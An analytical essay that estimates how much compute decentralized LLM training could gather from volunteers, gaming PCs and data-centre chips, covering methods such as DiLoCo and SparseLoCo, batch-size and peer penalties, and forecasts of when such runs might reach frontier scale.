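Avraham and colleagues report that demand far exceeded the number of places. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, 208 of which got in at least once. The run refused 99.98% of the 3.3 million requests, mostly because it was full, but client software repeats requests automatically, so the number of people was much smaller.

If all 612 had joined at once, each with a typical contributor's hardware, they would have supplied about 180 H100-equivalents, fewer than Covenant-72B had in an average round. In practice, only tens of addresses were trying to join or taking part on a typical day.

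Half of those who gave up did so within eight minutes, and they might have waited longer with a better chance of a place. Others may never have tried once they heard the run was full. Still, the run was public for about five weeks, and demand in that time was enough to fill a run several times its size, but not one several thousand times its size.

### From gaming PCs to a usable pool

Pluralis's entry rules allow an estimate of how many home PCs could join a larger run of the same kind. The estimate starts with 100 million to 200 million gaming PCs and excludes those with too little memory, too slow a connection, too little available time or an unwilling owner.

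#### Memory

Few gaming cards have at least 24 gigabytes of memory. In the November 2026 survey, cards with exactly 24 gigabytes had a 2.32% share. The RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes, had another 0.36% in November 2025, according to HotHardware. Adding the two gives a middle estimate of about 2.7%.

Steam's memory figures are unreliable. The share of 24-gigabyte cards fell 3.08 points in one month, from 5.4% in October, and the share of 16-gigabyte cards fell more than 9 points. Players can't have replaced that many cards in a month, though IT之家 takes the change as a sign that new mainstream cards are spreading quickly. The sample varies a good deal because users choose whether to take part. Windows Central reports that the RTX 5070's share fell from 5.86% in September to 3.56% in October, as the proportion of respondents using Simplified Chinese dropped sharply.

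Steam also seems to misread the memory of some machines. PC Gamer (2026) reported that Valve had fixed a fault that gave the wrong memory size for some cards. When 16 gigabytes became the most common size in a later survey, HotHardware suspected another quirk in Steam's data collection, since older and cheaper cards with less memory are usually more common. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) reports a rise of half a percentage point in July 2026 in the share of machines with 64 gigabytes of graphics memory, although no gaming card has that much. Steam may be counting graphics chips that share the computer's ordinary RAM. An estimate of 2% to 5.5% for the share of suitable cards allows for most of these problems, and the true figure is probably nearer the low end.

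Most gaming PCs also have too little ordinary RAM, with well under half of the 80 gigabytes that Pluralis required. Its software uses RAM to hold the main copy of a stage's parameters and the running averages that guide each update, which frees memory on the graphics card. People who buy expensive cards often buy more RAM, so perhaps 20% to 40% of them would qualify. A different design might need much less, and the high estimate assumes that RAM excludes nobody.

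#### Connection and hours

Epoch AI gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a machine in their run might have to send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second at busy times. In their tests, exchanges between copies of a stage failed more often at 50 and 100 megabits per second than at 200. Most homes therefore upload too slowly for this design, although many have fast enough downloads. Fibre connections are spreading, so the share of homes with fast enough uploads might be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

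Another obstacle is that firewalls and routers often block incoming connections, as Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*. They discuss training on scattered machines, mainly those of universities, and think contributors should be able to join with a click, without changing their network settings. Their system does this by having every machine connect outward to a central server, but they have tested it only on models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

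How long a PC stays switched on affects how much it can contribute. A new machine in Pluralis-8B started with an out-of-date copy of its stage. For 400 updates it only received averaged parameters, and for another 100 it trained on real text without affecting the other copies. Each update took about 50 seconds, so a new machine needed almost seven hours before it contributed to the model, and a gamer who lent a PC for six hours every evening would have contributed nothing.

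Home PCs are useful only if they stay on for days at a time, which willing owners might manage between 25% and 90% of the time. The exception is a run designed for evening volunteers, which could use a shorter catch-up period at some risk to the training.

#### Willingness

Folding@home had 700,000 volunteers, equal to 0.35% to 0.7% of today's gaming PCs. They joined during a pandemic, for a cause that almost everyone understood, and most could take part without an expensive graphics card. An open language model may attract less sympathy. But owners of fast graphics cards are unusually interested in computing, and a project could pay them. Luo and colleagues list lasting incentives for contributors among the unsolved problems. The estimate assumes participation of 0.5% in the low case, 1% in the middle case and 5% in the high case, which would probably require payment.

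| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PCs | 100 million | 140 million | 200 million |
| With a card of 24 GB or more | 2% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| With enough RAM | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| With a fast enough connection | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| With a willing owner | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Share of time on and caught up | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| **PCs training at once** | 100 | 2,300 | 300,000 |
| Rated speed per PC (FLOP/s) | 1e14 | 1.3e14 | 1.5e14 |
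| H100-equivalents | 10 | 300 | 45,000 |
| **FLOP in 100 days at 20% utilization** | 2e22 | 5e23 | 8e25 |

Only the card's share comes from survey data, and the later percentages are judgements about the owners of such cards. These judgements are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low, so the true figure is probably well inside the range. The low case is a network about as large as Pluralis-8B's. In the middle case, 2,300 PCs do the work of about 17 servers, which gives them the same computing power as Covenant-72B's network.

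The high case assumes 300,000 suitable PCs working at once, which would be hard to achieve. They would still produce only about a fortieth of the 3e27 FLOP that a frontier run might use in late 2026.

### Smaller cards and smaller models

The 24-gigabyte rule excludes most home PCs, so relaxing it would help more than faster home internet. About three quarters of PCs in the November 2026 survey had 8, 12, 16 or 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. If software could use all of them, the high case would rise to around 3.5e26 FLOP, which is close to Grok 4's training compute but only about a ninth of the late-2026 target. This would also require about 4 million PCs running at once, nearly six times the number of volunteers Folding@home had.

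CrowdGPT, a volunteer project that appeared in 2026, avoids the memory problem by starting with a small model. Its *Crowd-v1* describes a model of about 657 million parameters that participants are meant to download and train together. The published weights are random numbers, so the released model is untrained. The listed dimensions imply 657 million parameters, but the description also gives a size of 502 million, which may be left over from a version with a smaller vocabulary.

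If CrowdGPT trained this model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, it would need about 5e19 FLOP. One RTX 5090 at 30% utilization could do that in ten days. A successful run would show that strangers can cooperate on a shared model, but it would provide almost no evidence of how much compute they could gather.

### How many machines would match a frontier site

Pluralis-8B's speed also gives an estimate that doesn't depend on guesses about owners. Its 105 machines together delivered about 9e15 useful FLOP/s, or 8.6e13 each. Matching a frontier site with 3e20 useful FLOP/s would take about 3.5 million such machines, all connected at once, or about 1.8 million if the site trained at 16 bits instead of 8.

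Even more home PCs would be needed, because the machines in Pluralis-8B were faster than most gaming PCs that meet its requirement for graphics-card memory. At 20% utilization, an average home card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory would deliver about 2.6e13 useful FLOP/s. Matching the site would take roughly 12 million such PCs, or 6 million at 16-bit precision. The survey suggests that 2 million to 11 million exist.

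These numbers depend on a network of millions of machines being as efficient as one of 105. With the same seven stages, 3.5 million machines would mean about 500,000 copies of each stage. Avraham and colleagues limited the last stage to 16 copies, even though that stage was slowing the whole run, because they expected more copies to drift further apart and make the model learn more slowly.

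## What is lost between pooled hardware and a trained model

The chips behind Covenant-72B probably made between a fifth and two fifths of the training progress they would have made in one data centre. A project with about 20 peers can tolerate that loss. But some losses grow with the number of peers, and a run the size of Grok 4 would need more than 10,000 peers like Covenant-72B's to finish in 100 days.

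### Slow links

Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years for training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections follows from the size of each merge. After every batch, a machine sends and receives a 32-bit number for each of the 671 billion parameters, at 60 megabits per second:

time per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 720,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Multiplying this by the run's 235,000 updates gives the 5,000 years. The factor of two covers sending and then receiving. Sending and receiving at the same time, using 16-bit numbers, would still take about 1,300 years. By the same calculation, only models with up to about 600 million parameters could merge within ten minutes over such a connection.

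Developers can cut this time by merging less often or by sending less data each time. Covenant AI did both.

### Merging rarely: DiLoCo

DiLoCo makes merging rare by letting each peer train its own full copy of the model for a while. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe a round as follows:

1. All peers start with identical copies of the model.
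2. Each peer trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each peer subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up everything it has changed.
4. The peers average these differences and use the average to update the shared starting model. They also add some of the movement from earlier rounds, called momentum, which speeds up changes that keep going in the same direction.
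5. Every peer replaces its copy with the updated model and starts the next round.

This calculation differs from ordinary training because the copies diverge after the first step, so each peer works out its corrections for a slightly different model. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between merges with only a small loss of quality. Charles and colleagues found that merging after every step gave the worst results. Beyond that, longer gaps made results slightly worse, though less so for larger models.

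In a simulation of training a 671-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed a link of 324 gigabits per second for the machines to spend half their time computing. DiLoCo, with 300 steps between merges, needed 1.7 gigabits per second, which is nearly 200 times less but still 28 times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

### Sending only the largest changes: SparseLoCo

For a single merge, a full set of changes to a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Covenant AI reduced this to about 2 gigabytes with a method called SparseLoCo.

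After 30 steps of training, a peer calculates the changes to its parameters as in DiLoCo and adds whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds, multiplied by 0.95 so that old leftovers fade. It then divides the parameters into chunks of 4,096 and picks the 64 largest changes in each. It rounds each chosen change to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and uses another 12 bits to record its position in the chunk. The peer uploads these changes and keeps the remainder for the next round, so a parameter that changes slowly but steadily eventually builds up a large enough total to be sent.

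Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this reduces the data by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

Merging only every 30 steps brings the total reduction in uploads to about 4,400-fold. Over the 60-megabit connection, the uploads for a run like DeepSeek-V3's would take around seven months instead of thousands of years, although few homes have a machine that could hold the model.

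Discarding so much information seems to do little harm. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 512 million parameters on eight workers and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Ordinary training reached 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when workers sent about 3% of the changes and 2.79 when they sent under 1%. Covenant-72B's peers sent 1.6%, which falls between those two settings.

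Sending 3% of the changes worked better than sending them all. Sarfi and colleagues think the store of unsent changes does the same job as DiLoCo's momentum. Without momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.87, which fits that explanation. Sarfi works at Covenant AI, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Time spent waiting

Lidin and colleagues compare how long peers waited in the two largest runs for which such timings exist:

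| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 72B |
| Steps between merges | 100 | 30 |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Exchange time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 82.1% | 94.5% |

Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's exchanges at 7 minutes rather than 8.3, which makes little difference. If INTELLECT-1 had merged every 30 steps, its machines would have spent only about 58% of the time computing.

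The 70 seconds that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B is hard to reconcile with their connection limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, a 2-gigabyte upload takes more than two minutes. Each peer also has to download the changes from all the others, which takes over eight minutes with 17 peers. A server with that connection would spend only about 65% of its time computing, unless it could transfer data while it trained.

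The limits may have applied to each of a server's eight chips, in which case the transfers would take about 80 seconds, close to the reported figure. Either way, 94.5% is not a reliable estimate of what a server on a single ordinary connection would achieve.

Downloads also grow with the number of peers. With 10,000 peers, each would download about 20 terabytes per round, which takes more than three and a half days at 500 megabits per second. A central server could add up the changes and send every peer the total. But if the peers had picked different parameters, that total would cover most of the model and be much larger than a single upload.

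Covenant-72B's servers delivered about 22% of their rated speed, so most of the shortfall occurred during the 20 minutes set aside for computing in each round, rather than while waiting for data. A server running at 40% of its rated speed would have finished its 30 steps in about 12 minutes. Some may have done so and then sat idle, because every round had the same fixed length.

### More copies, less learning

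Peers that train separately also learn less from each operation. Charles and colleagues trained models of nine sizes, using up to eight copies of each and merging them every 30 steps. The table shows how DiLoCo's final loss differed from that of ordinary training on the same amount of text. Negative numbers mean that DiLoCo's loss was lower.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
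|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550M | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4B | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10B | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These small differences matter because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. A model with a 1% higher loss needs roughly 20% more compute to catch up. Epoch AI interprets the results to mean that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a project would need 1.5 times as much for the same quality. It extrapolates to 10,000 copies and gets a factor of 6.

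The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data allows a check. For a model with N parameters and M copies, it gives

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

In these experiments the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, so compute grew with the square of N. The extra compute needed to cancel the effect of M copies is therefore

M^(2 × 0.0116 / 0.0985) ≈ M^0.24

This comes to about 1.6 for 8 copies and 9 for 10,000. Epoch AI gets its factor of 6 by fitting the same kind of curve through 1.5 at 8 copies. Both the 9 and the 6 are rough guides at best, because 10,000 copies is 1,250 times the largest number tested.

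The penalty also depends on model size. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight copies needed only about 1.3 times as much compute as one copy, so the factor of 1.5 may be too pessimistic for large models. But the penalty may not keep shrinking. Separate curves fitted for each number of copies predicted that four copies would reach a lower loss than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but in the actual run their loss was 0.3% higher, the same gap as at 2.4 billion.

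Epoch AI's curve implies a penalty of about a factor of 1.7 for Covenant-72B's 17 copies. The real penalty may have been smaller, because the finished model performed about as well as K2, which used similar compute in a data centre. But Covenant AI had better training text, which could have hidden a penalty of that size.

Large pools would still be useful even with a factor of 6, because on Epoch AI's curve, doubling the number of copies adds about 75% to the useful compute. The number of tokens that all the copies process at once is a harder limit.

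### Batches that are too large

Each Covenant-72B peer processed about 393,000 tokens per step, so 17 peers processed 6.6 million. With 10,000 peers, each step would use 3.9 billion tokens. The run's 1.1 trillion tokens would then last only 280 steps, and the peers would merge their copies about nine times. Covenant AI used 1,500 steps to raise the learning rate to its full value at the start of training.

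Larger batches can replace steps only up to a point. A batch is a small sample of text, so it gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and more tokens make the estimate more accurate. While batches are small, doubling them roughly halves the number of steps needed. Once the estimate is accurate, more tokens hardly improve it, and the model still needs almost as many steps. The critical batch size is roughly where this change happens. A common approximation for ordinary training is

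tokens needed ≈ minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 63 million tokens. If that were also the critical batch size for Covenant-72B, batches of 3.9 billion tokens would require about 60 times as much text for the same result. At Covenant-72B's settings, 160 peers would reach 63 million tokens per step, and the other 9,840 would add very little.

DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does, which helps somewhat. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size grows with the number of model copies, M, roughly as M^0.34. Going from 17 copies to 10,000 would raise the best batch size about ninefold if the trend held far beyond eight copies, the most they tested. But the number of tokens processed per step would rise almost 600-fold.

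Giving each peer less text per step would leave peers waiting on exchanges again. If each of 10,000 peers processed one 2,048-token sequence, the total would be a reasonable 20 million tokens per step. But one of Covenant-72B's servers needs only about 0.2 seconds per sequence, so it would compute for 6 seconds over 30 steps and then spend 70 seconds exchanging changes, even if exchanges took no longer than they did with 17 peers. Exchanging changes every 500 steps instead of every 30 would bring the share of time spent computing back up to about 60%, with an unknown loss of quality.

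The limit is less severe for a larger training run. A dense model trained with 5e26 FLOP, the estimated compute for Grok 4, at 20 tokens per parameter would have about 2 trillion parameters and train on 41 trillion tokens. Batches of 3.9 billion tokens would then allow about 10,000 steps. That may be enough to train a useful model, but DeepSeek-V3 took 235,000 steps. The batches would also be 3.5 times as large as those in Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt cluster, even though that cluster has a hundred times as much compute.

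A project can avoid most of this loss by having fewer, larger peers, because the penalties depend on the number of copies rather than the number of chips. Twenty sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each could match Grok 4's compute in 100 days with only 20 copies. But the project would then need 20 owners of large data centres, who have little reason to join a decentralized run.

### Fitting the model into memory

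Large models require peers with a lot of memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working value, 2 for the correction, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that guide each update. A full copy of Covenant-72B therefore needs about 1.15 terabytes, which fits in the combined memory of eight B200 chips (about 1.4 terabytes) but not eight H100s (640 gigabytes).

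SparseLoCo also has to store the unsent changes. Lidin and colleagues made room by moving data in and out of the chips' memory, since a peer doesn't need the running averages and the unsent changes at the same time.

A model with 2 trillion parameters would need about 33 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 180 B200s. If every peer had to hold a full copy, each would need a cluster of more than 20 servers to join the run.

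The alternative is to split the model into stages, each of which passes its results, called activations, to the next. Pluralis did this with a design close to SWARM, which Max Ryabinin and colleagues proposed in 2023. Epoch AI explains that splitting suits large models because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the computation. The machines therefore do more computation for every bit they receive.

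Splitting a model across machines lets small cards take part but creates constant network traffic. In Pluralis-8B, the activations for one sequence of 4,096 tokens would have totaled 671 megabits. At the run's minimum connection speed, each transfer would have taken more than three seconds, while a typical contributor's card needed about 0.3 seconds for its share of the calculation.

Avraham and colleagues solved this by building the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Each token's activations normally consist of 5,120 separate numbers. In Pluralis-8B, the layers can produce only activations that the receiver can reconstruct exactly from about 51 numbers and a part that both machines already have. The sender transmits only those 51 numbers.

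This restriction reduces the number of trainable parameters from about 12 billion to 8.6 billion. Avraham and colleagues report that it did no harm in smaller experiments. At full size, they compared Pluralis-8B only with a data-centre run that had the same restriction, so the comparison can't show how the restriction affects performance at that size.

With compression, contributors spent about 0.14 seconds waiting on data for every 0.28 seconds of computing. They could work on another sequence during much of this wait. Contributors with fast cards and slow connections spent more time waiting than computing.

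The remaining traffic was still heavy for such small machines. Avraham and colleagues planned for about six transfers of activations and corrections per second, or 40 megabits per second, not counting the averaging between machines that held the same stage. A Covenant-72B peer uploaded about 12 megabits per second on average while doing almost 50 times as much useful computing.

Machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 updates, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 updates. The averaging ran in the background and did not delay training. Between rounds, the copies drifted apart slightly faster than their average moved, and Avraham and colleagues suggest that averaging twice as often could help. But that would use more bandwidth, and averaging was already the largest part of a contributor's traffic at busy times.

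Splitting a model across cards also reduces the number of copies, so ten thousand cards that each hold a hundredth of a model make only 100 copies. But every card still needs a sequence to work on, so the batch can still grow too large. If 3.5 million machines like those in Pluralis-8B had one sequence each, they would be processing about 14 billion tokens at once, 13 times the batch in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. Dividing each sequence among several machines would lower that number but add more traffic.

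### Dropouts and bad work

Machines fail in ordinary data centres too. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace a faulty chip and resume from a saved copy, but a decentralized run has to continue as machines leave.

Pluralis-8B's training tolerated the loss of machines fairly well. When many contributors left at once around update 40,000, the model's loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand updates. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in averaging, and it recovered once the failing machines were gone. Pluralis removed any machine that failed two of its last three averaging rounds.

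Strangers can also submit useless or harmful work. In Covenant-72B, the validator tested a sample of uploads by applying each one to the model and measuring whether the model then predicted text better. It tested both on text assigned to the peer for training and on other text. A peer whose upload helped more with the other text got a negative score, since it had probably copied someone else's work. Lidin and colleagues also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single peer could dominate a merge.

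Pluralis instead used a central service to verify that each machine ran unmodified software before it joined. The service gave each approved machine a signed pass that other machines could check for themselves. Epoch AI expects good engineering to overcome the problems of unreliable and untrusted machines. That seems reasonable for tens or hundreds of peers, but a validator checking 10,000 uploads would need far more computing power or have to test a smaller share of them.

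Discarding uploads also wastes compute. Covenant-72B merged the work of only 69% of its active peers, and those peers ran at 22% of their rated speed, so only about 15% of the network's rated speed went into training the model. A data centre running the same chips at 40% utilization would have achieved about 2.6 times as much. If the penalty for 17 copies was also as high as a factor of 1.7, the data centre's advantage would have been about 4.5 times.

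### Why reinforcement learning is easier to pool

Much of the work in reinforcement learning needs very little communication. Here, usually after pretraining, a model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. The machines that write the attempts don't need to exchange anything with one another. They download the current model and send back text, which is small.

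The machines that write attempts also don't need the latest version of the model. Epoch AI notes that developers often use attempts from a version 2 to 5 updates old, so a machine can keep writing while a new version downloads. A machine that only writes needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter rather than 16, because it stores no corrections or running averages.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes generated attempts for QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, while separate machines did the training. Generating the attempts took about four times as much compute as the training, partly because Prime Intellect discarded any group of attempts that all did equally well. Such groups don't show how to change the model, and discarding them meant that each update needed more attempts.

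INTELLECT-2 had many more nodes than Covenant-72B, but its 800 nodes never had to merge 800 copies of the model, so it doesn't show that pretraining could work with that many peers. The node count also doesn't show how powerful each node was.

Downloads could still exclude home users. At 16 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, so each new version would take about 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second. No single gaming card could hold it at that precision either. Generating text is also limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, so the same number of operations takes more chip-hours than in training. A pool's H100-equivalents therefore overstate how many FLOP it could contribute by generating text.

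The training part of reinforcement learning still needs a central cluster. If the work were split as it was for INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run as large as Grok 4 would leave a fifth of the work, 1e26 FLOP, for that cluster, which would need about 38,000 H100s for 100 days. The pool could do the other four fifths, but only after someone had pretrained a model for it to start from.

### What has worked together and what is on paper

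Epoch AI argues that decentralized training at frontier scale is technically feasible by combining methods that have mostly been tested separately. In its example, which starts from INTELLECT-1, halving the bits per number and sending only a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times as large. Because a larger model also needs more text, the run could use 64 times as much compute. Streaming DiLoCo, which sends parts of the model while training continues, might double the model's size again and quadruple the compute again.

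Together these steps give a run of about 1.5e25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but only 3% of Grok 4's compute, so the example falls short of the frontier. Stronger compression could allow a larger run, and Covenant-72B has already used much stronger compression than the example assumes. Covenant-72B is also 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1, which supports the first part of the argument. But it trained on about the same amount of text, so it used only eight times as much compute.

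Some other methods have even less evidence. Epoch AI mentions experiments with rounding each change to 1 bit but says nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. CocktailSGD combined rounding with sending only some of the changes for models of up to 20 billion parameters, but it fine-tuned existing models rather than training new ones.

The largest extrapolation is in the number of copies. Covenant-72B merged at most 20 copies at a time, and Pluralis-8B had 8 copies of its first stage and about 16 of each of the others. Sarfi and colleagues went up to 32 workers with much smaller models and report that SparseLoCo kept its advantage over DiLoCo. Going from 32 to 10,000 would be about a 300-fold increase, much larger than the increase in model size that Covenant-72B achieved.

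A frontier-scale run on small cards would also have to both split the model across machines and strongly compress the changes that copies exchange. Covenant-72B compressed those changes but required every peer to hold the whole model. Pluralis-8B split the model, but its machines exchanged a small share of their parameters uncompressed.

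## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A decentralized run is very unlikely to match the leading developers' largest run by the end of 2030. Extending past growth and counting the available hardware both lead to this conclusion. But a decentralized project with a few tens of millions of dollars could plausibly exceed the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

### Extending past growth

If both sides keep growing at constant rates, the wait until decentralized runs catch up is

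years to catch up = ln(gap) / ln(decentralized growth / frontier growth)

The gap is the number of times larger the frontier run is today, and ln is the natural logarithm. With decentralized runs growing 20x a year and frontier runs 5x, the gap shrinks fourfold every year. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that catching up would take five and a half years at these rates. Its essay doesn't show the calculation, but a 2,000-fold gap gives the same answer:

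ln(2,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5.5 years

The growth rates matter much more than the gap. Doubling the gap adds six months to the wait, while cutting decentralized growth from 20x to 10x a year doubles the wait to 11 years. If decentralized runs grow 5x a year, the same rate as frontier runs, they never catch up.

The gap has probably widened since then, because Covenant-72B still holds the decentralized record at 4.8e23 FLOP while the plausible frontier target has risen to about 3e27 FLOP, roughly 6,000 times as much. The table gives the wait in years from October 2026.

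| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier grows 3x | Frontier grows 4x | Frontier grows 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 10x | 7.3 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 5x | 17 | 39 | never |
| 3x | never | never | never |

Even under the most favourable combination of estimates, decentralized training doesn't catch up with the frontier until 2031. Recent growth looks closer to the rates in the bottom two rows. The record for decentralized training compute grew about 5x a year between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about 3x a year if the months since then are included. To catch up by the end of 2030, decentralized runs would have to grow 24x a year if the frontier grows 3x a year, or 39x if it grows 5x.

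The formula also does not account for the supply of chips. If decentralized training grew 20x a year and the frontier 5x, they would meet at about 7.6e31 FLOP. To do this in 100 days at 40% utilization, a decentralized project would need some 22 billion H100-equivalents, about 700 times all the AI chips sold by mid-2026. If the frontier grew only 3x a year, they would meet at 4.7e29 FLOP, and the project would still need over four times as many chips as had been sold by mid-2026. Supply would therefore stop the growth long before most of the dates in the table.

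### Ceilings and a moving target

Epoch AI's comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin imply 100-day training runs of about 2e25 and 3e27 FLOP, respectively. Epoch AI concludes from these figures that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they do today, and that their fast growth could last another 3 to 6 years.

Those durations fit growth of 4x a year, at which a 50-fold increase takes 2.8 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 6.1. At 20x a year, the same increases would take 1.3 and 2.8 years. Epoch AI may have used the rate at which the gap shrinks instead of the rate at which decentralized runs grow. The difference affects the forecast because the trend would need five and a half years to reach the frontier, which might just be possible if it can last six years but not if it ends within three.

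The frontier also keeps moving while decentralized runs approach these ceilings. Starting from 3e27 FLOP in October 2026, the largest run would grow as follows:

| End of year | Growing 3x a year | Growing 4x a year | Growing 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.2e28 | 1.7e28 | 2.2e28 |
| 2028 | 3.5e28 | 6.6e28 | 1.1e29 |
| 2030 | 3e29 | 1e30 | 3e30 |

A Folding@home-sized run is already about 150 times too small. A Bitcoin-sized run would match today's plausible target, but by the end of 2030 it would be 100 to 900 times too small.

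Better chips would raise the Bitcoin ceiling somewhat. If performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year, $30 billion of hardware at the end of 2030 could do about 1.1e28 FLOP in the same time. That is still around a thirtieth of the slowest frontier projection in the table.

If decentralized runs returned to growing 20x a year today, they would reach the Bitcoin ceiling in September 2029, when frontier runs would be 25 to 110 times larger. The $30 billion ceiling is generous, since it is roughly 80 times Bittensor's reported yearly budget.

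### Counting the hardware

The supply calculation starts with the machines that exist and removes what a project can't get or can't use:

usable compute = stock × share offered × rated speed × utilization × time / peer penalty

The peer penalty is how many times more compute a run needs because its peers train separate copies of the model. The stock here is the data-centre chips running outside the five leading developers in September 2026, assuming those developers' share has not changed since the end of 2025.

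In the middle case, a project gets 3,000 H100-equivalents and in 100 days produces a model equivalent to one trained the ordinary way with about 3.2e24 FLOP. The last two columns show the result of changing one factor while keeping the others at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | FLOP with the low value | FLOP with the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock (H100-equivalents) | 12 million | 15 million | 19 million | 2.6e24 | 4.1e24 |
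| Share offered to one run | 0.0025% | 0.02% | 1% | 4e23 | 1.6e26 |
| Utilization | 15% | 25% | 40% | 1.9e24 | 5.2e24 |
| Peer penalty | 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1e24 | 5.0e24 |

The share offered changes the forecast 400-fold, while the other three factors together change it about 20-fold. The share offered also has the least evidence to support it. Its low value gives a network a little larger than Covenant-72B's. Its middle value needs the equivalent of one owner lending about 1,300 B200s. Its high value means 150,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost more than $900 million to rent for 100 days at $2.60 an hour each.

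Setting every factor to its low value gives 6.5e22 FLOP, about as much as INTELLECT-1 used. Setting them all to their high values gives 5e26 FLOP, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. Neither combination is very plausible. A network of 300 chips has too few peers to incur a sixfold penalty, and one with 190,000 chips could keep its penalty to 1.3 only if a handful of owners supplied nearly all of them.

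The peer penalty affects the quality of the model but not whether a run passes a compute target, because the three definitions of "frontier-level" count operations. Without the penalty, the middle case comes to 6.5e24 FLOP and the highest to 6.6e26. Training at 8 bits could double both, which would make the middle case about 1/230 the size of a 3e27 FLOP run and the highest about half the size. Home computers would add less than a tenth to the middle case.

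### Matching one large site

A single comparison shows how much the losses matter. Suppose a project wanted to match the 300,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gave for one of the largest data centres in December 2025. With a peer penalty of 6 and machines working at 63% of data-centre efficiency, it would need

300,000 × 6 / 0.63 ≈ 2.9 million H100-equivalents

This is about 18% of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in the same essay. Without the penalty, the project would need 480,000, or 3%.

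Both loss figures come from other settings. The sixfold penalty is extrapolated from 8 copies, and Avraham and colleagues measured the 63% on only about 105 GPUs. Multiplying the two figures is reasonable because the 63% measures the machines' relative speed at processing text, not how much the model learned from it. But nobody has trained a model on a network where both losses occur at these sizes.

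The leading sites have grown too. With the same losses, a decentralized run would need 8.1 million H100-equivalents to match the roughly 850,000 at Colossus 2. That is 26% to 32% of all the AI chips running in September 2026.

Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates the losses separately in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which examines whether a developer could hide a large training run from regulators by spreading it over many small sites. In most of the paper's cases, each site has at most about 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, and the run can last up to two years.

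His simulator multiplies the losses from merging rarely, compressing the changes and training many copies. Rare merging costs 2% to 10% of the compute, and compression about 1%. The number of copies matters far more, leaving anywhere from 90% of the compute useful down to 15%. Some of his cheapest configurations are:

| Training compute after losses | Sites | Chips | Efficiency | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
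| 1e24 | 2 | 32 H100s | 80% | $1.6 million |
| 1e25 | 34 | 544 GH200s | 37% | $31 million |
| 3.8e25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 15% | $441 million |
| 1e26 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 39% | $3.8 billion |

Rahman's simulator gives an efficiency of 15% with 625 sites, which is equivalent to a penalty of 6.6. Epoch AI's curve reaches a penalty of 6 only at 10,000 copies. Rahman describes his extrapolations as typically pessimistic, so the true loss may lie between the two estimates.

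Efficiency is higher in the last row because that design splits the model across pairs of sites and merges the copies every three steps. But the chips in that design seem to spend most of their time waiting for data. If the run took the full two years, they would average less than 3% of their rated 8-bit speed.

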